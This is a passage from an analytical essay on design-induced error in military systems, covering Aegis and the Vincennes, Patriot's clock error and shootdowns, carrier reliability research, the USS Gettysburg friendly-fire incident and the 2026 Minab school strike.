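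The idea of mode confusion is more useful for predicting which designs will cause trouble. A designer can check beforehand whether one input has two effects, whether different modes look alike on the display, and whether the system changes modes without a command. The GPS receiver would have failed a simple check of whether a user could mistake what it displayed after losing power for what it had displayed before.

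Sarter and Woods's simulator study provides some evidence that such predictions work. They built its tasks around difficulties they had already found in the questionnaire and in training, and most of the 20 pilots had trouble with several of these tasks. The pilots did well on the routine tasks, so general incompetence does not explain the result. But everyone had flown or trained on the same type of plane, so the evidence supports predictions about more pilots, not about a new design. Similarly, A320 pilots in training mixed up the plane's two descent modes fairly often, so anyone counting those errors would have had reason to expect the same mistake on a real approach.

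Predictions of this kind can also produce many false alarms. Someone still has to judge which of Byrnes and Sturton's 52 unclear transitions could kill people, and that depends on things outside the software, such as how much time the user has to notice. An analyst with a chart of the A320's modes could have found the problem with the shared window, but the chart would not have shown that the plane would be less than a minute from a mountain.

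## Why do armed forces keep fielding equipment that invites error?

Armed forces keep fielding such equipment largely because they decide what to build years before its users can try it. By the time users find a problem, telling them to work around it is cheaper than changing the design. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this argument in *Machine Failing*, and the histories of Aegis and Patriot support much of it. But people also noticed problems with Patriot and handed them to offices that did nothing, and consulting users earlier would not by itself have prevented that.

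### Requirements first, users last

An American weapon traditionally begins as a list of requirements. Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025) describes the requirements process as the first step in acquisition, which determines what everyone else buys or builds. A contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers a system to meet those requirements. Software engineers call this sequence the waterfall model, because work flows down from each stage to the next and does not return. The people who will operate the system usually give feedback only during the late tests.

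Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that, while still developing the concept, designers make 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety.

He describes three ways this sequence leads to accidents. Designers who seldom talk to operators produce confusing displays and controls. They also don't learn how operators will really use the equipment, so some hazards stay hidden until it is in service. And when late tests reveal a hazard, changing the design is so slow and expensive by then that the program goes ahead anyway.

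The waterfall model survives partly because it suits contractors and procurement officials. According to Ding, established contractors hold lucrative contracts built around the model and could lose work to more flexible competitors, while senior procurement officials have spent their careers with it. Accident inquiries put little pressure on either group, because the officers who staff them tend to avoid investigating how the military bought the system. Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Vincennes report and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. This is a crude measure, since the same report recommended changes to the equipment.

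### The altitude display that Aegis did not get

Matt Jaffe was a systems engineer at RCA in the mid-1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, which made him one of the few people on the project who had used similar equipment in combat. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the Vincennes's crew later had to work out for themselves. He told Ding that he ended up "literally screaming" at his boss about it.

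Jaffe acknowledges that his managers had some valid objections. Space on the display was limited, operators might have had too much to read, and the radar's beam was so tall that the calculated rate of climb or descent could have been unreliable. An indicator that sometimes showed a climbing plane as descending might have caused errors of its own. But his supervisor's final argument was that the Navy had never asked for the indicator. The Navy had responded to RCA's written specification with a single meeting of a few hours, and it had sent senior officers who had never operated such systems.

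Ding presents this as a failure to consult users early. But Jaffe was close to being a user, and he raised the matter early. He lost because he had no power to change what the Navy had ordered, and consulting more operators would not solve that problem. The story also depends on Jaffe's memory of an argument nearly 50 years earlier.

The Navy's later tests of Aegis were unlikely to expose such a weakness. Auditors from Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO) found that crews could work out the general direction, timing and type of the mock attacks. The auditors did their interviews before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so knowledge of the shootdown did not shape what people told them.

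Hawley gave Ding a similar account of an early Patriot interface. It did so badly in Hawley's user tests that, he said, "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." According to Hawley, the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding gives no figures from those tests, but he quotes 1983 GAO testimony that the Army went ahead with producing Patriot after tests identified major problems.

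### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

The computer followed a missile by predicting where the missile would be at the next radar look and searching only a small area around that point. The prediction depended on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second and then converted into seconds. One-tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one-third cannot be written exactly as a decimal, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. Each tenth of a second therefore came out short by about a ten-millionth of a second. There are 36,000 tenths of a second in an hour, so the error grew by about 0.0034 seconds an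 hour.

| Hours since the computer was last restarted | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the system was searching the wrong area and could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error in 60 to 90 seconds.

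The Army had known about the error for two weeks. On 11 February, its Patriot project office received data from Israel, where commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices would shut the system down. The Israeli data showed that the search area shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Tracking failed at a shift of 50 percent, and the error grew at a constant rate, so tracking would fail after 8 × 50/20, or 20 hours. The office did not do this calculation. Its officials assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours at a time, since Patriot's designers had expected it to spend only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia, however, Patriots were guarding fixed sites around the clock.

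The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot missile's tragic failure might have been averted* (1991), it had reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, before the attack.

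Dhahran is strong evidence that Patriot's developers did not know how soldiers were using it. It is weaker evidence that a rigid process fixes known faults too late, because the office corrected this one in five days and modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict. Ding writes that the correction was not a priority because specialists doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long, but Army officials told GAO that wartime transport delayed it. Either way, a warning that stated the limit in hours would have given the battery a chance to restart its computer before the attack.

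### Twenty years of Patriot tests

In the mid-1980s the Army set up MANPRINT, its program for fitting equipment to the people who use it, so Patriot had specialists considering its operators' needs for most of its service life. In 2006 the officer who represented Patriot's users in its development asked Hawley's team how 20 years of this work had missed the problems behind the 2003 shootdowns. The team reviewed the available assessments and test reports to find out.

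Hawley's answer, published in 2007, criticized his own profession. Its specialists had mostly examined controls, symbols and display features, using questionnaires and interviews to collect opinions on them. They kept to these methods while Patriot's crews went from operating the system to supervising it. Many of the human errors of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier test results, but nobody raised the alarm. The usual response was to call them isolated training issues that schools or units could fix later, and most were never dealt with. The documents did not mention the Vincennes or the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, although specialists had discussed both widely.

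Labeling a problem a training issue meant that nobody had to fix it. If a test reveals a fault in the equipment, the program manager must produce a "get well" plan before the Army will release it, and an independent evaluator monitors the repairs. If the test reveals a fault in training, other commands are responsible for fixing it. When Hawley's team helped test new Patriot software in 2006, the evaluator concluded that it could inform those commands but not require them to act.

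The Army also gave human performance a low status in testing by classifying it under supportability rather than system performance. Testers could therefore judge Patriot mainly by its hardware and software and treat the crew's difficulties as secondary, even though the designers relied on the crew to catch the computer's mistakes.

Hawley does not say who chose this classification, but he describes an organization in which it would have seemed natural. MANPRINT had separate branches for engineering, staffing, training and other subjects, which protected the offices that already handled them. Automation made the operators' job harder to learn, and because this was partly an engineering problem and partly a training one, it "fell through the cracks". Developers also had reason not to look for this problem. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*,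 Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) observe that developers who know little about human performance tend to assume that automation is beneficial in itself. Patriot's developers had expected it to reduce the need for training, so finding that crews needed more would have undermined part of the case for the system.

This happened again after the shootdowns. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more skill to use the 2006 software than the training standard at the time provided. Hawley's team still came under "enormous pressure" to support its release on the promise of later fixes, and the formal request for release mostly left out the human problems.

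This history supports Ding's theory but also poses a problem for it. Hawley agrees that a flawed concept is very hard to correct later. But the Army did ask Patriot's users for their opinions, and the answers didn't help much, because operators new to a system "don't know what they don't know". After 1991 the users themselves trusted Patriot too much. If designers had consulted them more closely, the users might well have asked for more automation.

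### The Kabul airlift

Ding tests his theory on the accidents involving the Vincennes, the Patriots in 2003 and the John S. McCain. He picked accidents that other scholars had already blamed on complex software or poor training, so that he could compare his explanation with theirs. All three are American, which he attributes to his access to records and interviewees. In the McCain's case, the Navy surveyed crews about the bridge controls only after the collision.

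This is a fair way to choose between theories of a given accident, but it can't show that the waterfall model makes accidents more likely. That would require comparing the accident rates of systems developed in different ways. The military used this model to develop most of its software, including software that never contributed to a disaster, so the model alone can't explain why these systems in particular failed.

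Ding's one contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when aircraft flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. The US Air Force planned the flights with Slapshot, a program from its own software unit, Kessel Run. Kessel Run grew out of a 2016 visit by outside advisers to the air operations center in Qatar. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, staff there were planning refueling flights by moving magnetic pucks around a whiteboard while a colleague typed the data into a spreadsheet. Kessel Run replaced the whiteboard with software and kept revising its programs in response to user feedback.

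Slapshot had seen only limited use before the airlift, according to *What can Kabul teach the military about evacuation missions?* (Everstine, 2021). On 23 August, the busiest day, it became so overloaded that the engineers had to call an outage. Liaison officers passed on what users needed, and the engineers made several repairs within 12 hours. The military's own account, *Kessel Run's SlapShot saves lives* (DVIDS, 2021), reports that loading times fell from between three and six minutes to about three seconds.

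The case shows that programmers who work closely with users can repair software quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that they can prevent accidents. Slapshot did fail, and it was not the only thing keeping the flights in order. Task & Purpose describes how a Google Doc shared among airmen helped spread arrivals over the day. The stakes were also different. Ding acknowledges that a mistake might have left a plane without a refueling tanker and forced it to land in a country that would not accept its passengers, which would have been serious, but the people involved would have had far longer to respond than a Patriot crew has.

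### Acquisition reform since 2025

The Pentagon has recently adopted some of what Ding recommends, mainly to get weapons into service faster. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a more flexible procedure the preferred way to buy all software for weapons, according to the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of the U.S. Department of War (the renamed Defense Department). Programs that follow this procedure must sign an agreement to involve users continuously. The strategy also calls for abolishing the military's central requirements process. In November, Hegseth promised that operators would work alongside engineers and give them "real-world user feedback", MeriTalk reported.

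GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that testing rules still generally did not require testers to seek users' feedback throughout development in the two types of program that account for most weapons spending. The auditors also found no evidence of the practice in the plans of the programs they examined. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of their 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The auditors finished their draft before the November reforms and did not assess them.

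In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons to shrink from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had been canceled or merged. By February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 programs in a fast-track category, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

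Hegseth argued that much of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of good weapons, and the strategy promises more testers and fewer managers of testing. Remaining staff told GAO that some of them now oversee weapons outside their expertise, and that troops are more likely to receive equipment with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They have an interest in the office's size, but Patriot's history lends their warning some support. Tests revealed Patriot's problems, but the Army fielded it anyway, and such problems are easier to overlook with less independent oversight.

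Hegseth has also said that the Pentagon will buy an "85% solution" and improve it over time, according to Steptoe's *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process*. This approach suits faults that users notice early and can survive, such as a planning program that loads slowly. It is riskier for a fault like Patriot's tendency to mistake aircraft for missiles, which may go unnoticed for years until it kills someone. Ding himself doubts that software for nuclear command should be developed this way.

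## Can a well-run organization make up for poor design?

A well-run organization can catch many of the errors that poor design makes likely, but only if its people practice together, know which equipment is faulty and have time to check. The best evidence comes from US aircraft carriers, whose crews do extremely dangerous work with few serious accidents. But the US Navy also shot down an airliner in 1988 and one of its own jets in 2024. Armed forces seldom redesign a weapon after fielding it, so it is important to understand why the practices used on flight decks did not prevent these shootdowns.

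### What researchers saw on the carriers

In the 1980s, three researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, followed the carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise through training and across the Pacific. They wanted to know how crews with so many beginners could be so reliable. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, helped to found the study of high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous, complex operations with far fewer serious accidents than anyone would expect. (Karlene Roberts is not the Roberts who wrote about the Vincennes.)

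Their best example is the gear that stops a landing jet. The jet's tailhook catches a cable stretched across the deck, and machinery below brakes the cable. For every landing, sailors set four engines by hand to suit the plane's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy a plane can pull the tailhook out, and one set for too light a plane can let the jet roll off the deck into the sea. Crew members repeat the settings over the ship's circuits, where as many as a dozen people in different places may be listening. Experienced sailors hardly follow the words until something sounds wrong.

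By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the Enterprise, which required about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Veteran sailors thought there had been six or seven serious setting errors across the fleet in 20 years. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one serious error per million settings. A deployment involves 30,000 to 40,000 settings, so at that rate a carrier would make a serious error about once in 25 to 33 deployments.

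An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but it flattens during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck who sees certain dangers must halt operations without asking an officer first. Nobody punishes a sailor for being wrong, and officers often publicly congratulate one who was right. Officers from different units argue over the next day's flying plan until they agree, and they rarely need a superior to settle it.

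Almost the whole crew of an aircraft carrier changes every 40 months or so, so nearly everyone is learning one job while teaching another. Rochlin and colleagues describe the ship as "one gigantic school" and think the constant turnover protects it from complacency. But this learning takes time at sea. On one carrier they followed, the Navy had cut the preparation for deployment by two weeks to save money, and the risks to people and equipment were "visibly higher".

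The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew general advice from aircraft carriers and similar organizations in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They write that reliable organizations treat small failures as warnings, resist simple explanations, watch the work itself closely, prepare to recover from errors, and let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank. They call this attitude mindfulness, and Hawley also describes it as "intelligent wariness".

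The carrier studies are weaker evidence than this advice suggests. The researchers picked organizations that were already doing well, so they could not show that accident-prone ones lacked the same habits. They also studied only part of what a carrier does. The opening chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* notes that flight operations are one of many complex tasks on board, along with navigation and weapons handling, and that the carrier is only part of a larger task force.

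### Accidents that more care may not prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw and operators can't see at the time. A tightly coupled system has so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

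Perrow thought that no organization could handle both unforeseen interactions and a lack of slack well. The first calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while the second calls for drilled obedience to a central plan. Aircraft carrier crews seem to manage both, since they follow strict procedures and still let any sailor stop the work. A defender of Perrow could reply that landing a jet is fast and dangerous but fairly well understood, because crews do it thousands of times and can see most of what goes wrong. Identifying an aircraft from a symbol on a screen during a battle is closer to what Perrow had in mind.

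The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The organization that controlled these weapons had as much reason to be careful as any, and no accidental nuclear war had happened, but Sagan found a series of close calls. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Tampa, Florida, but nothing exploded. The operators had been running a training tape that simulated an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for a real missile.

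Sagan argued that extra safeguards can interact and create new dangers, that people take less care when they think someone else is checking, and that units hide embarrassing near misses instead of learning from them. His argument fits the events near Karbala well, where three Patriot sites seemed to confirm the same false missile.

Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow did not say when an accident must happen, so even a long safe record does not refute his theory. Admirers of high-reliability organizations can respond to any accident by concluding that the organization was not highly reliable. For missile crews, it is more useful to ask whether the carriers' habits make accidents rarer. They could do so even if Perrow is right that accidents cannot be eliminated.

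### Practical drift over northern Iraq

Accidents can also happen when every unit is doing its own job sensibly. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots looked at the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi ones; no computer chose the target. An American radar plane was coordinating traffic in the area, but its crew did not warn the fighters.

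In *Friendly Fire*, Snook (2002) attributes the accident to what he calls practical drift, a slow separation between what people do and what the written rules require. Planners write rules for the worst day, when every unit depends on all the others. Most days are quiet, and some of the rules get in the way, so each unit adapts them to its own work while assuming that the others still follow them as written. This does no harm until the units have to depend on one another.

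Under the rules in Iraq, fighters were to sweep the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered it, so the F-15 pilots expected to find no friendly aircraft there. But the Army's helicopter crews had become used to going in earlier. They were also on a different radio frequency from the fighters, and their transponders were sending an IFF code meant for flights outside the zone.

Drift complicates the research on carriers. Rochlin and colleagues admired the way crews worked out their own, mostly unwritten, methods at sea. To people inside a unit, that kind of learning probably feels much like drift. One difference is that people on a flight deck work side by side every day, so they soon discover when their habits no longer fit together. The helicopter and fighter crews had far fewer chances to notice such mismatches.

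*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, uses the same accident to try out a model that treats accidents as inadequate control over safety at each level of an organization. An investigator using the model would ask who above the pilots should have noticed that the helicopters were entering early, and why that person didn't correct the habit or the rule.

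### Why the Vincennes did not work like a carrier

Gene Rochlin, one of the three carrier researchers, also asked why the same navy had failed so badly in the Persian Gulf. *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (Rochlin, 1990) bases its answer on a distinction between management and control that he took from his colleague Martin Landau. People who manage a situation accept that they don't fully understand it and correct themselves as they go, like a baseball player drifting back under a fly ball. People who control a situation rely on a model complete enough to predict what will happen, and act to keep events in line with it.

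The Navy had designed the Vincennes to protect a carrier group on the open ocean. In the Gulf, the ship was fighting small boats under a commercial air route. Rochlin argues that its crew had trained to activate an elaborate system of control, in which the only uncertainty would come from an enemy trying to deceive them. They had much less practice at identifying ambiguous objects.

On carriers, Rochlin had watched the tactical action officer combine reports from many sources into one mental picture of the battle. Sailors call this "having the bubble". He found little sign of it in the Vincennes inquiry. He thought the missile system had become the center of the operation and the tactical action officer one more source of information for it. The captain's main task was to decide whether to let the system fire, which made him "an authority rather than an expert".

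Rochlin contrasts the Vincennes with the frigate Sides, whose crew had simpler equipment and could try out different explanations of the unknown plane until one fitted. He acknowledges that the Sides was also a less valuable target and under less pressure. But he doesn't accept stress as an excuse for the Vincennes, because every warship has to work under stress. In his view, a ship whose crew can't use its systems properly in battle has failed as a weapon, however well its electronics perform. He calls the claim that Aegis worked correctly "perhaps the most misleading statement of all".

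This is a stronger version of the design explanation than one based on a missing altitude indicator, because it concerns the captain's whole job. But the evidence for it is indirect. Rochlin inferred how the Vincennes's officers worked from an inquiry whose investigators were not looking for a "bubble" and might not have recorded one. He had watched carrier crews only in training and exercises, not when hostilities were possible, so he could not know that they would have done better. Captain Rogers also held his fire after he had permission to shoot, which suggests that he was doing more than approving the machine's work.

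The crew of the Vincennes had some of the habits that the researchers admired. People spoke up freely, including the officer who suggested that the contact was a commercial aircraft. But when someone on a flight deck repeats a wrong setting, a dozen people who know the right one are listening. Too few people on the Vincennes were checking what they heard, so the mistake spread as more of the crew repeated it.

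### Two services with similar missiles

Hawley judged in 2017 that the Army's Patriot units had not been high-reliability organizations in 2003 and still were not. He credited the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong, adding checks before a launch, and beginning to teach crews how to question the computer's labels. But it had not made training much longer, and crews still left their posts before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred when a test departed from its script.

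Turnover alone can't be the reason, because carriers also replace their crews quickly. But a carrier keeps a core of long-serving petty officers who teach the newcomers, and its crew get more real practice. On a busy day they set the arresting gear between 600 and 1,000 times, and at every landing they see whether they got it right. A Patriot crew may never fire at a real target, so they have to learn from simulations, where they can meet only the surprises that somebody thought to include.

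Hawley also thinks that high-reliability units often need their own culture, which can put them at odds with their parent organization. They are therefore hard to create by order. He calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, which seems to conflict with his advice to become more like an aircraft carrier. The two views are compatible if better habits would make such accidents rarer without eliminating them.

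In a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. They argue that the two systems can do very similar things, so the differences in how the services use them must come from policy and training.

| What the computer does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | One automatic identification mode | Separate settings for sending IFF queries, labeling tracks and removing false ones |
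| Picks out threats and leaves the firing to a person | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favored automated decisions and the Navy favored human ones, and that both approaches led to disasters. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may be faulty.

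The comparison shows that two services can build very different habits around similar equipment, but it can't show which habits are safer. Each service had only one or two fatal accidents, in different wars and against different threats. The equipment also differs, since Aegis crews can turn on the identification settings one at a time, which Patriot's nearly all-or-nothing automation does not allow. The 1991 manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it is poor evidence of what that ship's crew had learned.

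Distrust of the equipment doesn't necessarily make a crew cautious, either. The same manual tells sailors that if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew who follow this advice will treat a friendly jet as hostile if the IFF fails when time is short.

### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for air defense for the carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships around it. The Gettysburg was of the same class as the Vincennes and also used Aegis. The group was in the Red Sea fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement that had been attacking ships with missiles and drones. Early on 22 December, local time, a few hours after the group's first strike on Yemen, the cruiser fired at two F/A-18s returning to land on the Truman.

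According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The pilot and weapons officer ejected before the cruiser's missile hit, and rescuers recovered them from the sea. The second jet's crew sped up and watched another missile pass one or two plane lengths behind them. Marine Corps Times reports that the cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

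The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation a year later. The summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little training together, weak cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody effectively challenged the captain.

The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an Indian Air Force officer's reading of the investigation, adds that the cruiser was with the group on only 23 percent of flying days in the first three months of the deployment (Shukla, 2026). One official told investigators that the ships got two days to practice sailing as a group and had needed more. Aviators could not remember anyone from the cruiser's air-defense staff attending the strike rehearsal. The ship's crew had a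 few printed slides from the briefing, but these did not include the plan for the defending fighters.

Rochlin and colleagues found it strange in 1987 that naval units could keep separating and rejoining and still perform well. A patient-safety newsletter, APSF (2003), warned that a battle group can be reliable only if the carrier and its escorts work together. In the Truman's group, the ships' crews knew their own jobs but not each other's plans. The Gettysburg's crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

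The equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been dropping out, including for about three hours that evening. According to Shukla, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 failures a day in the ship's encrypted IFF during the previous week. The IFF failed five more times in the last five hours before the shootdown, about twice the earlier rate. The crew reset the equipment each time and did not report the failures, although the group's standing orders required fully working IFF on every American ship.

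This looks like practical drift. A sailor who resets the same equipment 11 times a day has good reason to see a failure as routine. Meanwhile, the group's commanders kept assuming that their ships could tell friend from foe. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch took over in the Gettysburg's combat information center while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. They saw unknown contacts that a working system would have shown as friendly.

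Other sources of information were also weaker than usual. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The crew had little time to sort this out, since Shukla's timeline puts the first launch about a minute after they detected the two tracks. But investigators found that the information available to the captain, taken as a whole, showed that firing was wrong. They concluded that he had poor awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

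The group also worked under command by negation, in which a subordinate commander may act unless a superior forbids it. Patriot's automatic mode works the same way, launching a missile unless somebody steps in. The watch officer responsible for stopping the Gettysburg gave no order to do so for almost five minutes after the first report that it was firing, and by then somebody had already radioed, "Stop shooting at us."

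Challenging a captain is harder than the carrier studies might suggest. In 2001 the US submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing boat and sank it. APSF notes that the sonar operator did not question the captain's actions, although the job required it, and that the crew's reliable habits had broken down within hours. The Gettysburg's captain, whom the Navy replaced soon after the shootdown, had telephoned his superiors that night to object when they sent returning strike jets to help defend the group. He was worried about the very thing that went wrong, but he still fired.

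### How much of it was software?

The Navy put most of the blame on people and criticized the captain most heavily. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted sailors throughout the chain of command, partly for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. That reliance seems inconsistent with the CSET account of a Navy that trains its crews to favor human judgment.

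But Navy officials also told reporters that the IFF problem was not confined to one ship. One said the Navy had found a flaw "across the board" in how the IFF worked with other systems. According to TWZ, the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis, including this one. It has also started 15 training initiatives. Ding would probably look further back, at how the Navy bought software with this flaw.

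More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and the flaw was widespread, but the Gettysburg is the only one known to have shot down an American jet. This is some evidence that other crews were making up for poor equipment. The evidence would be stronger if the Navy published its near misses, or if all the ships had faced conditions equally likely to cause the mistake. Probably few of the others had friendly jets returning at night, just after a missile attack, with a new watch on duty.

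The software flaw was not enough by itself to cause the accident, but the accident would probably not have happened without it. TWZ writes that a working IFF would have identified the jets correctly. A one-sentence warning at the change of watch might also have saved the jet, by telling the crew that the IFF kept failing and that a missing reply was therefore not evidence of a hostile aircraft. The warning would have taken almost no effort and required no new software.

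Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted he too had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group. He wrote that an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to ask more questions and back each other up better. If he is right, the fault lay partly with commanders who could have given the cruiser more time with the carrier or kept it out of the role until its equipment worked.

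### What doubt costs in combat

On a flight deck, a sailor who is unsure can stop operations. The jets circle or try again, and the ship loses some fuel and a few minutes. Much of what the researchers admired depends on this, because an organization can reasonably let its most junior member halt the work only if halting is usually safe. Halting is more dangerous for a missile crew, who may lose the ship if they hold their fire on a real cruise missile.

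The Navy's crew on the Stark prepared too late for an attack, and its crew on the Vincennes fired on an airliner a year later. Rochlin points out that the planners of nuclear forces had worried for decades about both kinds of error, launching by mistake and failing to launch when ordered. They could add many layers of restraint because a mistaken launch would be so catastrophic. Aegis and similar systems have to respond too quickly for most of those layers.

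An organization can also make a dangerous system safer by using it less. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Crews then needed permission for each engagement, and a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can give it. According to Hawley, this "took Patriot out of the fight". The restriction protected friendly aircraft very well but left soldiers and civilians on the ground exposed to ballistic missiles, and they were lucky that Iraq fired no more. The Gettysburg's mistake had a similar but smaller effect. Shukla reports that the group sharply cut its flying afterward and adopted more restrictive air-defense procedures.

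Better organization can give crews much of the information they lack, such as which equipment is failing, what their own aircraft are doing and which errors the computer tends to make. It can also bring in independent information from outside the ship. But a crew can't correct a software flaw that affects the whole fleet, and practice can't give them more time to think when a missile is one minute away. In those cases, somebody has to change the equipment or accept the risk.

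The carrier research can't show how well good habits hold up in war, because the researchers mostly observed training and peacetime operations, when crews did not have to weigh safety against the demands of fighting an enemy. Rochlin and colleagues expected the balance between safety and effectiveness to shift in wartime. They also described the Navy as a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit that a unit is not ready until the danger is serious.

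In May 2025, less than five months after the Gettysburg's mistake, the Truman lost another F/A-18 when an arresting wire failed during a landing. U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributes the failure to a faulty damper, with inadequate maintenance, too few sailors and insufficient training as contributing factors, on a ship strained by combat. The accident happened in the part of a carrier's work that the researchers had used as their best example of reliability, although it was not one of the setting errors they had counted, and one lost jet doesn't discredit the record of the 1980s.

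## Does the reading apply to software that helps choose targets?

The reading applies only in part. On 28 February 2026, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran. Design-induced error can explain how the school stayed on a list of military targets for years, but not why commanders approved strikes despite warnings that their intelligence was old, if press reports are right that they did. A Patriot or Aegis crew reacts to something in the air, often within a minute, whereas the people who planned the Minab strike were choosing buildings to attack, with the help of software, on the first day of a war that the United States and Israel had started.

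### What happened at Minab

At least two missiles hit the school while teachers were sending pupils home because the war had begun. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths, reports that weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk. As far as anyone knows, only the United States had this cruise missile in the war. The school building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. Amnesty International concluded that the school was hit individually, so it was probably not hit by stray missiles aimed at the base.

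The US government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress only that the incident "correlated with a US strike". The explanation that American officers chose the school by mistake, using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, comes from unnamed officials who described a preliminary military inquiry to reporters.

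Death counts also differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave one of the higher figures in March, and CNN's Cohen quoted an even higher one from Iranian state media in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
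| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen in July | 182 | 168 |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168 | 123 to 125 |

Airwars has names for at least 157 of the dead, which makes its count the most reliable. According to the prosecutor, an earlier Iranian total of 168 covered everyone who died, so the figure of 182 may come from counting all 168 as children and then adding the adults again.

### The chatbot or the analysts

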